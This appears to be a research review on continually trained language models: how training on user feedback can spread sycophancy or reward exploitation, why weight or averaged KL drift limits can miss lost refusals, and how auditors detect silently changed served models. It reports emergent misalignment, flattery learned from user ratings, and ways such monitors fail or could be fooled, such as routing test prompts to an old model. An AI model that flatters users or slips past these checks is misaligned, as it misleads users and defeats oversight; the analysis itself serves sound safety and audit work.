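A user's written reply can give a developer more information than a click. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability the model assigns to each token of its own answer with and without the user's next message in its input. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains, the complaint might lower the probability of an extra token from 0.6 to 0.15. The training signal for that token is then ln(0.15/0.6) = −1.39, and the update makes the token less likely.

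In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent, and it also improved on the other four measures: general chat, hard technical prompts, creative writing and knowledge. A 4-billion-parameter version improved more on general chat, but its score on the hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8 per cent. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also report gains in instruction-following and personalisation from training on conversations derived from the same collection.

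This is the best evidence here that ordinary conversations can move a model towards what people want without making it less capable overall. But none of the five measures tested whether the model still refused dangerous requests. The conversations were also old logs of people talking to other models, so the trained model could not influence the people it learned from. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever the user privately values. A model trained this way would therefore learn to be brief if the user wants that, but it might also learn to flatter a user who likes flattery.

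Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train an agent while people are using it. A separate model reads each reply, scores the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral, and extracts any correction as a hint. The system trains in the background and switches to new weights at set points. In an experiment with simulated users, the agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions. This shows that continuous training can work technically, but it gives little evidence of what real customers would teach the agent.

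Live feedback also covers only the answer the model gave, so a satisfied user can't report that a different one would have been safer. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which an agent makes one attempt at a task and gets one piece of feedback before the user moves on.

### Whether bad habits spread

A model that learns to exploit one reward may also behave worse elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related scenarios and often to quite different ones. The unnecessary questions described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* are a milder case of this. If this happened to Composer, closing a loophole in its coding reward might not undo everything the model had learned from exploiting it.

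In an extreme form of this, called emergent misalignment, misbehaviour learned in narrow fine-tuning spreads to unrelated subjects. Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that most of the quick recovery seen after a little corrective training disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that scores can shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

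Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the broad misbehaviour appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping training early prevented it and kept an average of 93 per cent of the task performance. In a second set of experiments, on medical data, stopping early kept untruthfulness from spreading in only 67 per cent of cases.

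These experiments mostly used deliberately bad training examples, which are a poor match for ordinary customer feedback. The remedy is also harder to apply to continual learning, because training for a product like Composer has no planned end. Cursor could pause updates when the reward stops rising, but a new feature or a change in its users could make the reward rise again. Cursor's release tests would therefore need to cover honesty and refusals as well as coding, since a habit that spreads could first appear in behavior the reward doesn't measure.

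## Whether the size of a weight change predicts the change in behaviour

A drift limit needs a measure that rises when a model becomes more dangerous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version evaluators examined, but does not specify what to measure. Candidates include the distance between the two versions' weights, the number of weights changed, the KL divergence between the models' outputs, scores on a fixed test, and the state of the internal features that produce refusals.

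KL divergence has been the best predictor, but mainly of how much general ability a model loses. A model can stop refusing harmful requests with little sign of it in any of these measures, so they can supplement direct tests of refusals but can't replace them.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts catastrophic forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates supplied answers, and others by reinforcement learning (RL) on their own answers. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. The RL versions learned the new task with little loss elsewhere, while the supervised versions forgot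 more as they improved.

One experiment used a small image network to compare many possible predictors of forgetting. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Forgetting was the drop in its accuracy on clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measurement | R² |
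|---|---|
| KL divergence, D(original‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, D(new‖original) | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, weighted by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

The fit with KL divergence was weaker for the language models, at 0.71, but the measure is still convenient for continual learning because it uses only inputs from the new task. A developer could calculate it on each batch of user requests without listing everything the model could do before.

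Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the small network's output distribution least, as measured by KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that RL causes less forgetting because it keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original.

The number of changed weights was a poor measure of how much training changed the model. Reinforcement learning seemed to alter few weights only because the bfloat16 format rounded small changes away. When the researchers trained with 32-bit numbers, every weight changed, yet the model performed identically.

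### Replications and exceptions

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters forget less after RL than after supervised training. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would have an R² of about 0.27.

In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised training on general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and lowered the model's score on other tasks by 14.0 points, while RL on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 and lowered it by 0.9 points. Any single limit on divergence that stopped the first update would also have stopped the second. Divergences measured on different tasks may not be comparable, which is a problem for a product whose mix of user requests changes.

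*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct exception. The RL model had a larger KL divergence than the supervised model but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68 per cent of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52 per cent for the supervised model. The study covered one 3-billion-parameter model, and the RL run started from the supervised version, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

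RL doesn't always keep a model close to its starting point. Among the policies that solve a task, it tends to find one near the starting model, but for a hard new task even the nearest may be far away. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that RL can move a model's language without limit, and that capping this movement also caps the reward the model can reach. A strict limit on drift could therefore block the improvements that continual learning is meant to deliver.

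### Refusals lost to harmless training

Shenfeld and colleagues tested abilities, and none of their benchmarks measured whether a model still refused dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but averaged the results with those from the other tasks.

Qi and colleagues had reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, film reviews or code. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the test on newer models with ordinary instructions and answers. These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

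| Further training | Harmful requests answered | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, adapter only | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter only | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Guo and colleagues found that when training could change all the weights, a model trained on 5,000 examples lost far more general knowledge than one trained on 100, but answered slightly fewer harmful requests. When they trained an adapter on 5,000 examples instead, the model lost about 3 points of general knowledge and answered seven times as many harmful requests as the original. A fixed test of general ability would therefore have given a misleading warning about harmful behaviour in the first case and almost no warning in the second. The study covered only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters,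 so larger ones may be less fragile.

RL with automatically checked answers has a better safety record than supervised training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested models before and after training on mathematics or code, using five sets of unsafe prompts. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after RL and rose by 25 after supervised training. The supervised models came from other groups and were trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

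One 32-billion-parameter model was also an exception to the average. On the largest prompt set, RL raised its harmful rate from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, an increase several times the margin of error. Two models trained from the same original with supervised learning reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent.

Cho and colleagues give a condition under which RL leaves safety unchanged. In their idealised model, the change in the safety rate is

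|Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where s is the safety of each kind of answer and w grows exponentially with its reward. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same however far the model moves. This is plausible when the reward is a correct sum. It fails when users reward a model for complying with requests it should refuse, so what the reward favours can matter more than the size of the update.

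One worst-case limit on the change in behaviour depends only on the distance between the two models' outputs, but it is loose. If a model's refusal rate falls by 10 points, from 90 to 80 per cent, the limit allows for a change of 33 points. A regulator who relied on it would have to forbid many harmless updates.

### Flat and steep directions

Distance in weight space predicts risk badly because a network's behaviour is far more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. Take a model with two weights, and let u and v be their changes since the audit. Suppose its probability of refusing a malicious request is

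1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2.2 + 0.1u − 20v.

The certified model has u = v = 0 and refuses 90 per cent of the time. Three updates have these effects:

| Update (u, v) | Distance moved | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 89.9% |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 55% |
| (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 89.1% |

The first two updates move the weights equally far, but only the second does much damage. The third moves them ten times as far but lowers the score by less than 1 point. A distance limit of 0.5 would therefore allow the second update and block the third.

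The Fisher approximation to the KL divergence, ½δᵀFδ, accounts for this difference. The output is 200 times as sensitive to v as to u, so an equal step in v causes 40,000 (200²) times as much divergence.

In real networks too, weight changes of similar size can have very different effects on behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two RL-trained versions of a coding model whose weights differed by similar amounts in nearly every layer. The first and last quarters of the layers had almost no effect on the behaviour in question, while eight layers near the middle accounted for about half of it. Guo and colleagues, however, found that the final layers mattered most for refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that the layers that control one behaviour also control another.

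Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe earlier work in which removing 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safe behaviour when the weights were chosen for their role in safety, but had a negligible effect when they were chosen at random. However, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) found that freezing part of the network failed to preserve safety adequately, probably because the relevant information is spread across many weights.

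Springer and colleagues show how training, because it follows the slope of its objective, can curve into a steep direction after starting at right angles to it. Steep directions would seldom matter if updates were random. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 steep directions, a random update would put about one millionth of its squared length into them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement in the steep direction grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as the fourth power, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by at least 16. The result covers only the early part of training, and the main experiments don't test the fourth-power law.

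An "overlap score" measures how much of an update lies in directions that matter for safety. When training changed all the weights, the score separated most dangerous datasets from harmless ones, but it missed one dangerous dataset. When training used adapters, the score showed no clear relationship with harm. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of safety to a gradual drift in dangerous directions, and criticises earlier work for measuring only the size of the change.

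Even the direction of a weight change predicts behaviour imperfectly. *TensorMutation* (2026) predicted how training faults would change a network's weights and compared these predictions with real faulty networks. Predictions closer in direction to the real change tended to match the faulty behaviour better, but the median correlations were only 0.24 and 0.34.

### How an average hides a reversal

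KL divergence measures the change in outputs directly, so it avoids the problem of flat and steep directions. But developers usually average it over many requests, which can hide rare harms, just as a certified limit on average loss can.

Suppose again that one request in 10,000 asks for help with a serious attack. The certified model refuses 99 per cent of these requests, and the updated model refuses 1 per cent. The divergence on such a request is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, but this adds only 0.00045 to the average divergence across all requests. Suppose another update only raises the share of replies that open with a friendly phrase from 50 to 60 per cent. That adds 0.020 to the average, about 45 times as much. A limit of 0.01 on the average divergence would therefore block the update that changes the style of replies, but allow the one that makes the model help with nearly all the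 attack requests.

The same dilution can happen within one reply. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned for telecommunications with versions that had received no safety training, and found that their outputs on unsafe prompts differed mainly in the first few tokens. If the first five tokens of a 500-token reply each shift by 2 nats and the rest don't change, the average shift is 0.02 nats per token, even though those five tokens may decide whether the model refuses.

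Measuring divergence on harmful requests alone works better. *DataShield* (2026) sorted harmless training examples by how much they damaged safety. Models trained on the low-risk examples diverged very little from the original model on a set of harmful prompts.

Even an average over harmful prompts can hide failures. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on average degradation still allows severe degradation on some prompts. For example, an average limit of 0.1 nats allows 5 per cent of prompts to degrade by 2 nats each, which could cut the probability of a safe reply to those prompts from 90 to 12 per cent.

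One method limits the share of safety prompts on which a model's performance can degrade by more than a set amount. In the main experiments, at most 5 per cent of prompts could degrade by more than 0.1 nats. The method preserved safety better than existing defences in three models trained on data that was half harmful. An auditor could use a similar limit to trigger a new audit, although the permitted 5 per cent could still include the most dangerous requests.

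Small divergences can also build up quickly over successive updates. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), on robot control, gives a simple case in which every update shifts a bell-shaped distribution by the same amount. The divergence between neighbouring versions stays constant, but the divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of updates. If each of the 67 Composer checkpoints possible in two weeks diverged from the previous one by 0.0001 nats, the last would diverge from the original by 67² × 0.0001, or about 0.45 nats.

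*MMLA* (2026) proves a limit for updates in any direction. With the same 67 steps, the probability of any response could change by at most 67 × √(0.0001/2), or 47 percentage points. The limit holds separately for each input, so if the developer measures divergence only on the training conversations, there is no guarantee for requests outside them.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after training models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. Emergent misalignment differs from a simple loss of refusals because the model may volunteer harmful advice when asked an innocent question.

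A very small update can produce the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that researchers have done so with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest rank possible. It is an eighth of the size of the rank-8 adapter described earlier and about 0.05 per cent of the size of the layer it modifies.

The size of the weight changes still affects behaviour within a single training run. Schreiber and Goldstein found that a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. But only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently, and larger models tended to be affected more, so the safe step size may differ between models.

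Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three explanations: training strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, the model infers a harmful intent from the data, or the training process favours broad changes. It may be possible to partly predict the effect before training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on test questions to predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow training. If this method works for ordinary updates, it could help auditors choose which questions to repeat.

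### Tracking refusal features across updates

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. It calls this "differential interpretability" and describes it as a research gap. For example, if 50 features implemented refusal, software could inspect those 50 after every batch of training. This might be faster than testing thousands of prompts, and it might detect damage before the model's answers changed.

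Some of the necessary tools exist. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and a feature is often a direction in that space. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes work that found a single direction controlling refusal in each of 13 open models. Other researchers have found several directions or a more distributed mechanism, so checking only one direction may be incomplete. *SafeTune* (2026) provides software that locates refusal directions in any checkpoint and scores the checkpoint on seven benchmarks. It cautions against certifying a model on a higher refusal rate alone, because a model that refuses everything would score well on that measure.

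*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks features with a dictionary built before the update. Because the dictionary stays fixed, any difference in which features are active must come from the training. Features related to code changed even when the training was unrelated to programming, a side effect an auditor would want to find.

In some experiments, features and behaviour change together. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) trained five coding models on harmful examples. Their probability of beginning a reply with a refusal fell from 52–92 per cent to 3–7 per cent, and the internal directions associated with harmfulness rotated by an average of 54 degrees. A protective training method limited the rotation to 20 degrees and restored most of the refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction also drifts during ordinary instruction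 training, mostly early on.

But a model's behaviour can change even when its internal direction for a feature does not. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The direction for honesty had not rotated, so a check for rotation alone would have missed the misalignment. Shifting the trained model's activity along the honesty direction found in the original model raised its honesty score from 46 to 79 per cent.

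In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights to change how the models behaved, then trained them further. The behaviour sometimes largely reverted, although no training run undid more than 2 per cent of the edit.

Guo and colleagues show how this can happen with refusals. After training on 100 harmless examples, the model still had its refusal mechanism, but the mechanism no longer determined the output. The internal signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew faster. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 per cent of its original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were also enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero.

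Feature checks can also raise false alarms. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that the components supporting refusal gradually changed even while a model was being trained to refuse. An auditor who required the original components to remain could reject an update that improved safety.

A more useful check would compare the strength of the refusal and compliance signals at the output, as Guo and colleagues did, using a broad set of dangerous requests. This check needs only the start of each reply, so a developer could run it on every checkpoint and run full tests only on those where the gap between the signals had narrowed. A model can still begin with a refusal and then comply, so auditors would also need to read some complete answers from checkpoints that passed.

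## Whether outsiders can tell that a served model has changed

Someone who has a model's weights from before and after a change can measure how far the model has drifted, but customers and regulators usually have only its name and its answers. Several inexpensive tests can detect from those answers that the model has changed, though they seldom show what changed or whether the change made the model less safe.

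### What a model's name guarantees

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in those results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its dangerous-capability scores came from other internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months, but customers could have followed the changes by reading its release notes.

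*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked.

Critics, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. In the programming test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the scoring counted these answers as failures even if the code was correct. The new format could still break a customer's software, but it didn't mean that the model had become worse at programming. OpenAI also openly offered the two versions as different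 models, so the study did not detect an undeclared change.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit stays accurate. In September 2025 Facchini asked four models to act as venture capitalists, decide whether to fund a start-up with a language-learning tool, and name an amount in euros. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name, gender, origin and university. Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times, which made 5,400 calls per model. Facchini repeated the audit in September 2026 with the models then on offer, and again five weeks later with six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

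By the second round, only one of the original four models was still available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name but has since announced it will shut the model down in January 2027.

Every model gave more money to graduates of Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua than to graduates of less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini chose this effect because it is large enough to track, and does not argue that it is unfair. When GPT-4.1 was given byte-for-byte identical prompts a year later, the elite graduates' average advantage fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. An advantage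 for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero on the same measure.

The evidence for this change is weaker than 5,400 calls per round might suggest, because the founders had only 36 different names. When Facchini treated the names as the sample, the nine measured effects had changed as a group (p = 0.005), but no single effect was significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage for elite graduates rose only from 0.37 to 0.38 over the next five weeks, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

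Facchini also compared each original model with its provider's successor:

| Provider | Elite advantage, Cohen's d | Elite advantage in euros |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 to 0.34 | 12,966 to 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 to 0.41 | 32,141 to 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 to 0.77 | 31,421 to 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 to 0.51 | 24,084 to 19,691 |

Whether the bias grew depends on the measure. Mistral's successor model gave elite founders a smaller advantage in euros, but its amounts varied much less, so the effect size d more than doubled. In DeepSeek's successor model, the bias shifted mostly to the decision of whether to fund a founder at all. The gap in funding rates between elite and other founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the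 bias had shrunk. DeepSeek's was the only change in the overall elite advantage that remained statistically significant after the strictest correction.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audited model can change while customers are using it. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, for instance with another safety filter, default setting or server configuration. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model itself. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but requests using the old name still worked. A September audit of 3.7 therefore described a model that customers could no longer reach by that name.

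A model that learns from its users doesn't fit neatly into either category. Each new checkpoint of Cursor's Composer is technically a replacement, but customers see one continuing product.

According to Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring", a bias can persist after the evidence for it is out of date. The preference for elite graduates probably comes from training data that many models share, so it survives when a provider swaps one model for another. It was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in the final round. But its size and form changed, and an audit measures those in only one model. A regulator could still rely on the 2025 audit as evidence that such models favour elite graduates, but not as evidence of how strongly they do.

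The theory offers less comfort about refusals, since even harmless further training can remove them.

Providers also control how long evidence about a model stays current, because they decide when to retire it. OpenAI and Mistral each promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, but each gave three for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Anthropic promises 60 days. Google promises no notice period for its stable models, although it gave three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. All of these notice periods are shorter than the year for which a New York bias audit stays valid.

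The study cannot show why GPT-4.1's answers changed. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic once redeployed a model with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. Either kind of change could look like new weights from outside. Facchini's 2025 records also don't include the model name that the server returned, so only the code that sent the requests identifies the model in that round as GPT-4.1.

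Two other results are reasons for caution. The elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol in five weeks, though neither model's name changed. Both shifts are larger than GPT-4.1's over a year. Facchini repeated the test on each model only once, so nobody can say how much of this is normal variation. For three of the four successors, the comparison also can't separate the new model's effect from other changes during the year. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds, so the data are a weaker test of it.

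### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) takes a more general approach, using a two-sample test to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The auditor collects answers to a set of prompts from a trusted copy, or from the same service on an earlier date, and later collects new answers to the same prompts. Software then counts the positions at which each pair of answers has the same word or character.

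Suppose the old answers to one prompt are "Paris is big" and "Paris is old", and the new ones are "Paris was big" and "Paris was old". The two old answers match in two positions, and so do the two new ones. An old answer and a new one match in 1.5 positions on average. The test statistic is

2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

If both sets came from the same model, the statistic would be close to zero on average. To judge whether 1 is unusually high, the software mixes the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a value at least as high as the real one, the test reports a change. Four answers are far too few for this, and Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each.

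The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from its answers to Wikipedia prompts. This is useful because outsiders rarely know what a model has been learning.

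Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to services that resell access to commercial models. It warns that passing the test does not prove that a service supplies the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

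*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses shorter, cheaper answers. The auditor asks a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. The audit compares 50 answers to each of five prompts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt. For the four models priced, an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for the stored answers.

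For those four models, the audit's decisions were correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. This average is a poor measure of false alarms because it covers 15 substitute models for every genuine one. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent would lower the average by only 0.3 percentage points. The method is also designed to catch resellers who swap in a different model, which is a much larger change than one night's learning.

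The audit also reacts to changes that don't alter the weights. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case, at least 99 of 100 audits detected a difference, although the same model was answering.

### Token probabilities and sensitive prompts

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, which makes small changes in a model much easier to detect. If the probability of "yes" falls from 60 to 58 per cent, an outsider would need thousands of sampled answers to notice from the text alone, but could see the change almost at once in the probabilities.

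In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and record the log probabilities for the first token of its reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches. The method therefore averages ten samples from each period and judges the difference between the averages against random splits of the samples. One request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

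To compare the accuracy of detection methods, researchers made hundreds of slightly altered models and calculated the chance that each method would score an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Probability tracking reached 91.5 per cent and model equality testing 67 per cent. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but small adapter updates were harder for every method to detect. Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers reached returned the probabilities that tracking needs.

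Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the statistic they tracked exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. The actual false alarm rate is unknown because none of the providers they asked confirmed a change.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the text a model returns. They search for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, as low as the service allows. At temperature T, a difference of Δ between the two tokens' scores makes the higher-scoring token e^(Δ/T) times as likely as the other. If T is 0.01 and the scores are tied, each token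 appears half the time. If an update moves the scores apart by only 0.05, one token becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other, which almost disappears from the output.

Researchers found border inputs for 78 per cent of 131 commercial services. A test that used five of these inputs, with three answers to each, scored 90 per cent on the same kind of comparison. Running it every hour costs $2.20 a year.

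With three answers, though, a tied prompt has a 2 × (½)³, or 25 per cent, chance of giving the same token every time, even if nothing has changed. An auditor who raised an alarm whenever a token went missing would get constant false alarms. Ten answers would reduce that chance to 0.2 per cent per prompt. In live monitoring, the authors instead looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts across 53 services in 23 days, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them.

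### A year of daily tests

Suppose an auditor runs a two-sample test on one service every day, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the model never changes, the auditor can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). With hourly tests, the expected number would be 438.

The auditor could repeat each positive test immediately and raise an alarm only if the second is also positive. False alarms would fall to 365 × 0.05², or about 0.9 a year. The chance of detecting the change on a given day would also fall, to 0.774², or 60 per cent, but a lasting change would have a 1 per cent chance of going undetected through five days of tests. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If both tests use the same stored answers, and those happen to be unusual, both can be wrong for the same reason.

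Another solution is an "anytime-valid" test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor looks. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a border input was equally likely to get answer A or B at the audit. The auditor starts with 1 unit and bets that A has become more common. Each A multiplies the stake by 1.6, and each B multiplies it by 0.4. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the model now always answers A, the stake passes 20 after seven answers. Detecting a shift towards B would require a second bet.

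In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test repeated without correction raised false alarms on 67 to 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. An anytime-valid test raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of them and still detected most of the real changes.

### Whether a detected change matters

The most sensitive tests are of little use for a model that is supposed to keep learning. A test that can detect a single training step could flag every new checkpoint of Composer. Each flag would be correct, but it would not show whether code suggestions had improved or refusals had weakened.

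The size of the statistical difference between two services' answers helps only a little in predicting how much their accuracy differs. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama services on programming problems, the size of this difference accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap. Two services could give very different answers and be equally inaccurate.

A harmful change can also escape the test. A new filter that acts only on questions about weapons would not affect the reply to the letter "x". The provider may also change one product but not another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Grok 4's average score for endorsing a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science rose from 33 to 71 on its website within two weeks. The score through the programming interface, where outsiders run most automated tests, stayed at 25. A provider that wanted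 to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

Cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run expensive ones, which is how Chauvin and colleagues suggest using probability tracking. An auditor could store a model's answers on the day of certification, compare later answers with them, and rerun the safety tests after detecting a change. If a model changes every few hours, the auditor might as well run the safety tests on a schedule.

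A fall in refusals would not show whether the weights or a filter had changed. Users face the same risk in both cases, but a developer needs to know which to repair. Finding out requires the provider's records or cryptographic proof of which weights are in use. Outsiders may also need permission to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, and they propose legal protection for good-faith tests.

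## Which responses work with strict firewalls

Continual learning requires information to move between processes that may need to be kept apart for safety. The use firewall prevents live use from changing the weights. This keeps users' private text out of the model, stops attackers from poisoning it, and removes any reward for manipulating people. The oversight firewall keeps monitors, audits and held-out tests out of training, so that a good result remains evidence of good behaviour. The audit firewall separates the auditor from the developer, so that the developer cannot shape the findings or learn the test questions.

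### Letting use inform training through a gate

A strict use firewall would rule out both in-deployment RLHF and the common practice of training the next release on users' feedback. Milder versions let information pass only from use to training and hold it at a gate first. The protection they still provide depends on what information gets through the gate.

The simplest gate is the delay created by freezing the weights, so that feedback shapes only the next audited release. This gives staff time to look for poisoned data. But a delay doesn't change what the training rewards. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a release with fixed weights, and OpenAI believes that user ratings contributed to its sycophancy.

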